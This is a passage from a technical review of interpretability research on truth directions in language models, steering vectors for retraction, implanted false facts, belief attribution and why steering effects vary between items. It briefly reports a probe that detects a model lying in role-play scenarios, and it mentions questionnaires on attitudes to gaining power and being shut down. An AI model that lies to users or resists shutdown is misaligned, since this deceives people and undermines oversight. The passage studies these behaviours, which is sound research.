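The formula accounts for the failure. The difference of means between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) when all the statements are affirmative and 2(t_G − t_P) when all are negated. A probe with weights t_G + t_P, computed from affirmative statements alone, therefore separates negated statements by

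(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

which is zero when the two vectors are equally long and negative when t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels t_P and leaves t_G. This is a real instance of the situation in the two-dimensional example above, where a shared direction existed and an unbalanced difference of means missed it.

t_G separated true from false statements almost perfectly on topics left out of training, whether or not the statements were negated. To test whether two dimensions were enough, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and for false statements on each topic. Two principal components accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation among these averages. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German, produced no clear third component. But the same two components accounted for only about 10 per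 cent of the variation in the raw activations, so truth explains only a small part of how activations differ between statements.

Bürger and colleagues also removed the two-dimensional subspace from the training activations and looked for a truth direction in what was left. They still found one for statements about cities, but it failed on the other topics, even though the training data included both affirmative and negated statements. The remaining cue was specific to cities, so a truth vector computed from one topic probably mixes the shared direction with cues of that kind. This result fits the idea that t_G and t_P carry most of what topics have in common. But when the researchers added conjunctions to the training data, the remaining direction also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics, so some shared structure lies outside the subspace. They therefore claim only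 that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, which is compatible with the domain-specific truth directions and context effects that other researchers report.

In their most demanding test, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, sometimes with a reason to lie and sometimes without. A classifier based on t_G, trained only on simple factual statements, told 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 94 per cent accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression, which had done just as well on unseen topics, reached 79 per cent. Two probes can thus perform equally well on data similar to their training data but differ considerably on less similar data.

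Both studies show that a researcher can read truth along much the same direction in many contexts. Neither steered the model, so they don't establish whether the model uses that direction.

### Steering models to retract their answers

Yang and Jia (2025) supply the missing intervention in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They studied retraction, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then takes it back without being asked. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", although in a separate conversation it correctly gives her birthplace as Chicago. They kept only wrong answers that the model's replies to separate questions contradicted, and added correct answers for comparison. They then inserted each answer as the model's own response and let the model continue writing.

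The models seldom retracted wrong answers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct retracted 26 per cent of its wrong answers to questions about professions and birthplaces, and 15 per cent of those to questions asking for a child of a given parent. The figures were 11 and 3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 13 and 1.5 per cent for Olmo2-7B-Instruct.

To test whether the models represented their errors as errors when they made them, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers from three unrelated question sets and applied them to the last token of each answer. The probes were poor at identifying correct answers but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. A model could thus have the relevant knowledge and still represent its own wrong answer as correct while writing it. A probe's result at a given moment may differ from the answer the model gives when asked directly.

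The steering vector was the mean activation for right answers minus the mean for wrong answers in the same unrelated data. Yang and Jia added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer, in a range of layers (6 to 14 in the Llama model). Subtracting it, which should make the answer seem wrong, led all three models to retract more than 70 per cent of answers. Adding it brought retraction close to zero.

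The vector may affect retraction only by changing how often the model stops writing after its answer, since a model that stops there cannot retract it. On the questions about professions and birthplaces, the Llama model stopped immediately in 74 per cent of cases without steering, 99 per cent when the vector was added, and 0.2 per cent when it was subtracted. Yang and Jia therefore appended the word "is" to each answer to force a continuation. The table gives the results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

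| Steering, with "is" appended | Wrong answers retracted, professions (%) | Retractions that were justified, professions (%) | Wrong answers retracted, parents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 83 | 14 |
| Vector subtracted | 97 | 50 | 82 |
| Vector added | 32 | 98 | 7 |

The vector still worked, so it does more than control when the model stops. The second column shows that it does not make the model more accurate. The model retracted 97 per cent of its wrong answers, but only half its retractions were justified. Since right and wrong answers were about equally common in the data, it must have retracted nearly all the right ones too. A vector that sets the verdict regardless of the facts should have this effect. So would a vector that simply makes the model contradict itself, and at excessive strength the Olmo model did start to follow its answers with "Nope".

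Evidence about the mechanism somewhat favours the first reading. Yang and Jia ran the steered model and copied only its attention value vectors at the last token of the answer into an unsteered model. Value vectors carry the information that later tokens collect from earlier ones. Copying them produced nearly the full effect on the questions about professions, with 98 per cent of wrong answers retracted. Copying the attention weights, which determine how much later tokens collect from each earlier token, raised retraction only from 57 to 59 per cent. The steering vector therefore seems to change how the model represents its answer, and the later text then draws on the changed representation. The same steering vectors also controlled retraction in a version of the Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned to judge its own answers, which worded its retractions quite differently.

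This study is also more informative about individual items than most, because its average result is so close to the limit that few items can have moved the wrong way. If the model fails to retract only 3 per cent of its wrong answers after the vector is subtracted, then the subtraction can have stopped it from retracting at most 3 per cent. Other items may still have shifted in the wrong direction, but too weakly to change what the model writes. The items are also alike, since each is a short answer to a factual question. In a preliminary test on mathematics problems, Yang and Jia subtracted the vector at the point where the Llama model had made a mistake, and the model then reached the correct answer in 20 per cent of cases.

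### Facts implanted by training or by prompt

If a truth direction reflects the model's verdict and not simply the facts, then changing what the model accepts should change the reading. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with false facts of varying plausibility. Some concerned recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to another league. Others were subtle technical errors, and a few were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, either by a persuasive system prompt or by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted. (They also edited the weights directly, which worked poorly.)

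Truth probes trained at layer 35 on ordinary true and false answers to general-knowledge questions mostly classified the implanted false claims as true and the real facts as false. This happened whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by fine-tuning, and the main exceptions were the egregious facts. So the truth direction largely follows what the model now treats as true, even when it is false.

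The prompted and fine-tuned models differed far more in their behaviour than in their probe readings. When the researchers told the models to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the false fact, the prompted models often gave it up, while the fine-tuned models mostly defended it. This suggests that the direction represents what counts as true in the current context. If so, a high reading does not measure how firmly the model holds a claim, and a steering vector that raises the reading may not produce a belief that the model will keep when challenged.

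Slocum and colleagues also looked for directions that could expose the false facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and collected another 20 facts that they did not implant. For each fact, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. These adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed the most plausible falsehoods implanted by fine-tuning, which were all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

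The same activation can therefore look true along one direction and false along another, so the truth direction researchers find depends on which falsehoods they include in the training data. This does not show that the model secretly disbelieves the fact, because the adversarial probe partly detected how ordinary a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

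Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, reached a different result for prompted facts using a different method, the Jacobian lens. This is a linear map that estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the final layer, and so which words it makes more likely. It requires no statements labelled true or false. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens readout while Qwen3-8B processed text that followed from a false fact in its prompt. The count was well above that with no fact in the prompt, so the model seemed to represent the fact as false.

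They then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, to train the model to accept whatever appears in the tag. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the original model relied on the fact without citing the prompt in 9 per cent of answers. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so in 86 per cent. The number of falsity words for tagged false facts fell to about the level for true ones.

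The original Qwen model seemed to reject prompted facts, whereas the truth probe on the Llama model classified them as true. Model size may explain the difference, as may the prompts, since Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger simply stated the fact. The text being processed may also have contributed. Because the original Qwen model did not act on the false facts, Sutradhar and Roger measured it on text written by the fine-tuned model, which may have been unusual for the original model in other ways. They got similar results from the prompt alone, however, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both results could also be right if a model can represent a claim as true in the current context while preparing to object to it. That would be hard to reconcile with a single direction for the model's verdict.

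### Beliefs attributed to characters

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for a representation of what a character believes, separate from the model's own judgment of what is true. A model would need both to read fiction well. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and labelled it by whether the character would believe it and, separately, by whether it was true (the "oracle" label).

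They trained a probe on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads, especially in the middle layers, could predict the oracle label. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. Both labels could be predicted from some heads, and probes on these could tell all four combinations apart with fair accuracy. Attributed beliefs thus seem to have their own directions, distinct from the truth of the statement, though in far fewer heads.

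In the steering experiments, the model answered two-option questions about what the character believed. The table shows its accuracy on stories where the belief was true, stories where it was false, and both versions of the same story.

| Steering of Mistral-7B-Instruct | True belief (%) | False belief (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
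| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Without steering, the model usually answered as though the character knew everything the reader knew. Steering with the direction for a mistaken belief doubled the model's accuracy on false-belief stories. Accuracy on true-belief stories did not fall by a similar amount, so the steering cannot have just reversed the model's preference for the true option. The direction for what the character believes had no useful effect, although probes could predict that label well from some attention heads.

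Accuracy on true-belief stories fell further in a harder task, where the model had to infer the character's belief from the character's actions. Steering with the direction for a mistaken belief raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 22 to 44 per cent but lowered it on true-belief stories from 91 to 61 per cent. A result like this does not by itself count against a shared direction, because the vector may push the model to interpret the character as mistaken in every story, which is correct for half of them. Accuracy measures whether that interpretation was correct, so it can't establish whether the vector had the same effect on each item.

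A text can state a character's belief outright or, as in Zhu and colleagues' work, leave it to be inferred from what the character saw or missed. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked whether models represent the two cases in the same way. A stated item says "Anna believes the cup is blue". In an inferred item, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol must think it is blue. In both cases, the model supplies the colour that completes a sentence about what the character thinks. The inferred items mentioned two colours and the order of events varied at random, so the model could not succeed by repeating the only colour or the last one.

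The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that finds a small subspace whose contents determine the answer. Suppose that the model is processing an item whose answer is blue, with activation a, and that a second item, the donor, has the answer red and activation d. The intervention replaces a with

a′ = a + UUᵀ(d − a)

where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. This copies the donor's position within the subspace and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The search adjusts U until the answer changes to red as reliably as possible.

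Steele and colleagues found one eight-dimensional subspace for stated beliefs and another for inferred beliefs. They then tested each subspace on the other kind of belief, using 72 items not used in the search. They measured transfer as a fraction of the control that a subspace had over its own kind of belief. In base models with at least seven billion parameters, transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97, while random subspaces had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was 0.89 from inferred to stated beliefs but only 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs.

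The subspaces overlapped only in part. Principal angles measure this overlap. The first is the angle between the two directions, one from each subspace, that have the highest cosine similarity. The second is the angle between the best pair at right angles to those, and so on. The first three angles had cosines between 0.53 and 0.59, and the other five had cosines below 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B has activations with 3,584 entries, and in a space of that size even the closest pair from two random eight-dimensional subspaces would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Only the first three pairs are therefore clearly related. Since a cosine of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees, the "shared core" that Steele and colleagues describe consists of directions that are related but not identical.

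The shared part is also not specific to belief. When the text stated both what Anna believed and what colour the cup really was, swapping the contents of the subspace changed answers about reality nearly as effectively as answers about Anna, with a transfer of 89 to 95 per cent. Steele and colleagues conclude that the subspace is a general-purpose slot for the value under discussion. Similarly, the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues responded to fear regardless of who was afraid.

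On their account, a second mechanism distinguishes belief from reality at the position where the model processes the question. Two further, nearly orthogonal subspaces determine whether the model's answer reflects the character's view or the facts. Changing them switched the answer between the two colours already in the text, without introducing the donor's colour. The pattern held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models.

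These experiments are well controlled but cover a narrow set of texts, with three templates and a handful of colours. Like the emotion steering of Reichman and colleagues, they support a shared subspace but do not show that one fixed vector would be enough. The change in activation, UUᵀ(d − a), depends on both the item and the donor.

### Commitment to a persona

The Bayesian sense of belief leads to an explicit prediction about fixed vectors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which treats prompting and steering as two ways of changing a model's commitment to a latent concept. Let c be the concept, for example that the assistant has a certain persona, and c′ the alternative. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the concept after a context x are

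log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the commitment the model starts with, and the second is the evidence in the context. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior and that examples in the prompt add evidence. With steering strength λ and N examples, the log-odds become

L = aλ + b + γN^(1−α)

and the model's belief in the concept is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The constant b is the starting point, a measures the effect of the vector, and γ and α describe how quickly evidence accumulates, with later examples adding less than earlier ones when α lies between 0 and 1.

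The term aλ follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear probe gives the log-odds of the concept, steering raises them by λ(w · v), so a is w · v. The effects of steering and examples add in the log-odds. Suppose a is 1, b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The model then needs 16 examples to reach even odds without steering, but only nine with λ = 1. At nine examples, raising λ from 0 to 1 raises the belief from 27 to 50 per cent. With no examples, the same change raises it only from about 2 to 5 per cent.

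Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with questionnaires that a model can answer in or out of character for a persona. They filled the prompt with varying numbers of questions already answered in character, steered the model at various strengths, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. The formula predicted the results closely. Belief rose along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, and steering shifted the curve sideways. Near the steep part of the curve, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength changed behaviour abruptly. These results support a shared direction for a persona within the range of steering strengths where the log-odds change linearly. Researchers who think that belief representations are curved would expect that range to be limited.

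The account also shows how a vector could shift a model's commitment equally on every item and still have opposite effects on the answers. The probability of an answer y depends on how each persona would respond:

p(y|x) = p(y|c) p(c|x) + p(y|c′) p(c′|x)

Suppose steering raises the belief in c from 50 to 88 per cent. If 90 per cent of speakers with the persona and 10 per cent of others give the answer assumed to be typical of the persona, the probability of that answer rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If both groups give it equally often, its probability stays the same. If the author of the questionnaire misjudged an item, so that 30 per cent of speakers with the persona give the answer and 60 per cent of others do, its probability falls from 0.45 to 0.34. That item would count as anti-steerable even though the vector raised the belief in c by the same amount as on the other items.

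## How much one steering vector's effect varies between items

Almost every result described so far is an average over items, and an average can rise even when steering has the opposite of its intended effect on a large minority of them. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure how much one steering vector's effect varies between items. Later studies have confirmed the variation and looked for properties of the training data that predict it.

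### Steerability item by item

Panickssery and colleagues had tested CAA on seven behaviours. Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, most of them questionnaires that Perez and colleagues had generated with a language model. The questionnaires cover political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes to things such as gaining power or being shut down. Tan and colleagues computed a vector for each dataset in each of their two chat models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen 1.5. They then measured each held-out item's steerability over multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5.

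Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In datasets with a high median, such as the one on accepting a neutral change of goals, most items formed a single broad cluster around the median. Two separate clusters were more common where the median was low, as in the dataset on myopic reward, which has questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. In some datasets one of the clusters lay below zero, and in several almost half the items were anti-steerable.

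A low average can therefore come from weak effects on every item or from strong effects in opposite directions that cancel out. The average slope is 0.1 if every item has a slope of 0.1, but also if half the items have a slope of 1.2 and the other half −1.0. Tan and colleagues call behaviours with a low median unsteerable. They suggest that the dataset may be too small or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that the questionnaire may group together behaviours that the model represents separately.

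The choice of multipliers does not seem to be responsible, since the overall pattern stayed the same when they computed steerability over other ranges.

### Bias towards answer letters and words

Tan and colleagues found that an item's steerability can be partly predicted from whether its positive answer is labelled A or B and, in datasets with yes-or-no answers, whether that answer is Yes or No. Average steerability differed greatly between these groups, even though the training data contained equal numbers of each. Neither letter had a general advantage. Steering worked better when the positive answer was B in the dataset on neutral changes of goals, and when it was A in one on self-awareness. Steering towards Yes tended to work better than steering towards No.

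Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias and distinguish it from models' tendency to favour a certain letter. A fixed preference for A adds the same constant to an item's logit difference at every multiplier, so it doesn't change the slope. The usual corrections for letter preference therefore cannot remove steerability bias.

A simple model shows how this bias can produce two clusters. Let z be 1 when the positive answer is B and −1 when it is A, and suppose that an item's steerability is

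s = β + δz

where β is the effect on the attribute and δ is the bias towards B. If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.9, items with the positive answer B have a slope of 1.2 and the others have a slope of −0.6. Half the items are then anti-steerable, even though the dataset is perfectly balanced and its average is positive. Balancing the letters keeps δ out of the average but leaves it in every single item.

In some datasets, the letters and words account for a large part of the variance between items. In others most of it remains unexplained, so the items must also differ in some other way. (Whether steering changes anything beyond such answer preferences is a larger dispute.)

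### Changed prompts and other models

The same study tested whether a vector still works when the instructions around the question change. In two of the four tests, the researchers computed the vector from ordinary prompts and applied it where the user's message encouraged or discouraged the attribute. In the other two, they computed it from prompts whose system message pushed the model one way and applied it where the user's message pushed the model the other way.

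Steering transferred moderately well to the changed prompts. Datasets that steered well under the original prompts usually still did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the Llama model and 0.69 for the Qwen model. But steerability fell on average, particularly in Qwen, and still varied between items.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between two versions of a prompt when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so similarity in behaviour explains only a small part of the variation. Tan and colleagues still regard the pattern as a practical problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

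Steerability also depended more on the dataset than on the model. The two models ranked the datasets similarly, with a correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. Further tests with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b gave similar rankings, so the poor results are unlikely to come from a quirk of one network. The similarity could arise because the models represent the behaviours in a shared way, or because some questions are badly written, since an item that its author misjudged may be anti-steerable in any model. These correlations compare whole datasets, so they do not show whether the same items fail in both models.

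A steering method may work better in some models than in others, even when the models agree on which datasets are easy to steer. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three related methods, none of them CAA, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DoLa compares the token probabilities implied by an early layer with those of the last layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown, without adding a vector. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs over examples of a task, such as giving the past tense of a verb. Task vectors replace an activation with one recorded while the model processed such examples.

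The earlier study of DoLa used only the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa helped Llama 7B, raising its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26 to 32 per cent. Of the nine other models they tested, only Pythia 6.9B improved. Five stayed the same and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44 to 39 per cent. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually over the layers. But in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low and then rose at the same layer, so an early layer provided little useful contrast. The results for function and task vectors also varied greatly between models. These results show variation between models rather than between items, but they are a reason for caution about findings from only one or two models, which include much of the work on CAA.

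### Seven ways of computing the vector

Better training prompts might help if the standard recipe captured the attribute badly. Braun and colleagues tested this in Llama2-7B-Chat on 36 of the questionnaire datasets. They compared the standard recipe with six alternatives that added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, with or without the final answer at the end of the prompt. They built each vector from 250 training items and tested it on 500 others in the same plain format.

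All seven prompt types moved the overall average in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. The share of anti-steerable items ranged from 29 to 43 per cent across prompt types and from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Even in the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of items were anti-steerable. In the six least steerable, about half were, and some prompt types lowered the average. The common test format may have favoured the standard recipe, but this cannot explain why the standard recipe itself failed so often.

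The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet their average effects were correlated across datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a master's thesis that extends the study, Braun takes this as evidence that the prompts give different linear approximations of the same behaviour. On this account, steering is unreliable when no single direction captures how the model represents the behaviour, and better training data would not help.

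Results for individual items complicate this conclusion. Across items, the correlations between the effects of different prompt types were much more mixed, and the effects of the vector from worked examples alone correlated negatively with those of many others. Which items fail seems to depend partly on the vector, because items that resisted all steering would fail with every vector for the behaviour. A better vector could therefore exist, even if none of the seven recipes produced it.

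### Agreement among the activation differences

Two properties of the training activations predict which datasets will steer well. The first is directional agreement, which measures how closely the differences for individual items match the steering vector. Write Δᵢ for item i's positive activation minus its negative one, so that the steering vector v is the average of the Δᵢ. Directional agreement is the average cosine

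c = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Δᵢ, v)

An agreement value of 1 means all the differences point the same way. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable items.

Disagreement also makes the steering vector shorter, because the parts of the differences that point in opposite directions cancel in the average. Two differences of equal length that point in opposite directions, for example, average to zero. In general, the squared length of the average is

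|v|² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢ · Δⱼ

Suppose that every difference has length L and that the average cosine between two of them is r. The N terms with i = j each contribute L², and the others contribute rL² on average, which gives

|v|² = L² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r]

With hundreds of items, 1/N is negligible unless r is very small, so |v| is about L√r. When all the differences have the same length, c is exactly |v|/L, so directional agreement and the shortening of the average measure the same thing.

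Braun divides the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is always at least 1, and it was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If the differences are roughly equal in length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees, and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. The lengths varied little relative to their mean, and this relative variation was similar in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun therefore attributes the unreliability to variation in direction rather than to items needing pushes of different sizes.

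Vector length explains part of the link between agreement and steerability. Datasets with low agreement produce shorter vectors, which have smaller effects at the same multiplier, so their average effects would be smaller even if the datasets differed in no other way. But a vector's length cannot change the sign of a linear effect, so the correlation between agreement and the share of anti-steerable items is more informative.

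Low agreement also need not mean that the behaviour has a different direction for each item. Under the standard recipe, each Δᵢ contains the difference between the letters A and B, with a sign that varies at random. Suppose that all items share an attribute component of length p, and that the letter component has length q and is at right angles to it. The letters cancel in the average, so the ratio is

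√(p² + q²) / p = √(1 + q²/p²)

This equals 2 when q is 1.7 times p and 4 when q is 3.9 times p. So a dataset whose questions evoke the attribute only weakly will have low agreement, even if the attribute has the same direction for every item.

Results from the other prompt types are another reason not to treat agreement as the cause of good steering. Instructions and worked examples made the differences agree much more closely. For the prompt types without a final answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data in most datasets. But these vectors did not steer better than the standard ones. Braun wrote the instructions and examples for whole datasets, so the differences may agree because they all contain the effect of the same added text. High agreement shows that the training pairs share something, but it may not be the attribute.

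### Separation along the steering direction

The other predictor is the discriminability index, written d′, which measures how well the steering direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones. The researcher projects all the training activations onto the line through the two means and computes

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 2 per cent of the activations when d′ is 4, and about 31 per cent when it is 1.

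The positive and negative activations formed tight clusters with no overlap in the most steerable datasets, but overlapped considerably in the least steerable. Across the 36 datasets, a higher d′ went with larger effects, fewer anti-steerable items and higher directional agreement. Braun's explanation is that adding the steering vector moves the mean of the negative activations onto the mean of the positive ones. If the clusters are tight, nearly all the negative activations end up where positive ones normally lie, but if they are wide, many do not.

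This explains why the vector may have too little effect on some items, but not why it has the opposite effect on others. Adding the vector raises every item's position along the line by the same amount, as it would for any linear reading, and d′ contains no information about how the later layers respond.

Braun also projected the activations onto directions from two other methods, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within them. Along these directions, the positive and negative activations overlapped little or not at all, even in datasets that steered badly. But Braun fitted the directions to the same 1,000 activations, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. Without a test on new items, the separation therefore can't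 show that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that the difference of means misses the right direction.

### How much the predictors explain

Both predictors come from one model and one layer, so the correlations might not hold elsewhere. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures in six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 questionnaire datasets, five on truthfulness and seven on safety, and built a CAA vector for each dataset at each layer. One of their measures is the same as directional agreement. Another, the signal-to-noise ratio, is closely related to d′:

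SNR = |v|² / (T₊ + T₋)

Here T₊ and T₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations over all dimensions. The square of d′ is 2|v|² / (σ₊² + σ₋²), so the main difference is that d′ includes only the variance along the steering direction.

Steering works better at some layers than others whatever the dataset, and better on some datasets than others whatever the layer. Either pattern could produce a misleading correlation. To control for layers, Bhattarai and Alhanai used a regression to subtract each layer's average from its values, then correlated what remained. They did the same for datasets. The table gives the results for all six models together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their ranks.

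| Measure | Pearson, controlling for dataset | Spearman, controlling for dataset | Pearson, controlling for layer | Spearman, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Directional agreement | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.05 |

The number of dimensions that the activation differences effectively occupy (last row) hardly predicts steerability once layers are controlled for. The two simple measures predict it much better. The correlation with the dataset held constant shows how well a measure identifies good layers for steering a given behaviour. The correlation with the layer held constant shows how well it identifies behaviours that are easy to steer, which is closer to what Braun and colleagues studied.

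Without controls, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so the ratio accounts for about 58 per cent of the variance in steerability. With either control, it accounts for about 55 per cent of the remaining variance. Some of this correlation may again be arithmetic, because the ratio includes |v|² and longer vectors have larger effects. But in five of the six models, the ratio predicted steerability on the questionnaires better than |v|² alone.

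These percentages refer to differences between the averages for datasets and layers. They do not include the variation Tan and colleagues found between items within a dataset. The measures can help a researcher decide whether a vector is worth trying, but they cannot identify the items on which it will backfire because they give only one number per dataset and layer. Braun's correlations come closer because they help predict the share of anti-steerable items, but they do not identify those items either.

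Bhattarai and Alhanai state that their results are correlations, as does Braun. A third factor could produce both good separation and good steering, and Braun suggests that it may be a coherent linear representation of the behaviour in the model. To test this, researchers would have to shape a model's internal representation and see whether steering improves, which Braun considers infeasible at present.

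Bhattarai and Alhanai favour a somewhat different explanation, that the behaviour has a true direction and good separation indicates that the difference of means has found it. They generated artificial activations containing a known direction mixed with many irrelevant ones, and computed steering vectors from 400 pairs. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction.

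This result shows that the explanation is possible, but the experiment assumes a single true direction, so it cannot test whether real behaviours have one. The artificial vector also missed the true direction only because of sampling noise, since the irrelevant components had the same distribution in the positive and negative activations. Repeated draws by Braun and colleagues showed that real vectors computed from a few hundred pairs contain little sampling noise. If real vectors miss a true direction by a wide margin, the error must come from a systematic difference between the positive and negative examples, and collecting more examples of the same kind would not remove it.

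## The case that belief directions depend on the item

Bhattarai and Alhanai put a single true direction into their artificial activations. Several groups that study truth probes doubt that real models have one. The strictest version of this view is that every proposition has its own direction, so the change in activation that makes a model more likely to accept "Paris is in France" has no effect on whether it accepts "Peter Pan can fly". A weaker version is that the directions may overlap somewhat, but most of what changes a model's judgment of an item is specific to that item, or to its topic or context.

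### A shared part and an item part

Let dᵢ be the direction in which a small push most changes the model's verdict on item i. It plays the same role as the sensitivity vector in the two-dimensional example above. We can write it as

dᵢ = g + uᵢ

where g is the average over all items and uᵢ is whatever is left for item i. If every uᵢ is zero, there is one shared direction and a single vector works everywhere. If the uᵢ differ but all lie within a few dimensions, the items have a shared subspace, and a handful of vectors can serve them all. If g is zero and the uᵢ point in unrelated directions, nothing is shared, and a vector computed from any number of items is useless on a new one.

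Low similarity between items does not prove that nothing is shared. Suppose that g has length 1, that each uᵢ has length 3, and that the uᵢ are at right angles to g and to one another. Each dᵢ then has length √10, and two items' directions have a cosine of

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (g · g) / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

In the average of 100 such directions, g survives intact while the item parts shrink to a combined length of 3/√100 = 0.3. The average therefore has a cosine of 1/√1.09, or about 0.96, with g. Its cosine with the direction of a new item is only

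1 / (√1.09 × √10) ≈ 0.30

At equal length, the average vector has 30 per cent of the effect of the item's own vector. More data would barely help, because even g, the part that the items share, has a cosine of only 0.32 with any item's vector. Averaging 100 items would recover g almost exactly, but it would still steer weakly. A researcher who compared only two items would conclude that they had almost nothing in common.

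A test on held-out items could tell these situations apart. The researcher would write many versions of each of 101 propositions, varying the wording and surrounding text, and fit a direction to each proposition from its versions. The researcher would then hold out one proposition and steer the model on it with each of these vectors, all scaled to the same length: the average of the other 100 directions, the best weighted combination of them, the proposition's own direction, and random vectors. The table gives the expected cosines. For the shared subspace, it assumes that the uᵢ still have length 3 but scatter at random within five dimensions.

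| Situation | Two items | Average of 100 and a new item | Best combination of 100 and a new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared subspace | 0.1 on average, widely scattered | 0.3 on average | 1 |
| Shared part, unrelated item parts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nothing shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worked example can explain weak steering but not backfiring. Since each uᵢ is at right angles to g, pushing along g has the same positive effect on every item. Items become anti-steerable only if the item parts also vary along g. If that variation follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be about 2.3 times the length of g for a third of the items to move the wrong way, the share Braun and colleagues measured. Item dependence can therefore explain anti-steerable items only if it is strong enough that an item's direction often reverses along g.

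### Probes from different tasks

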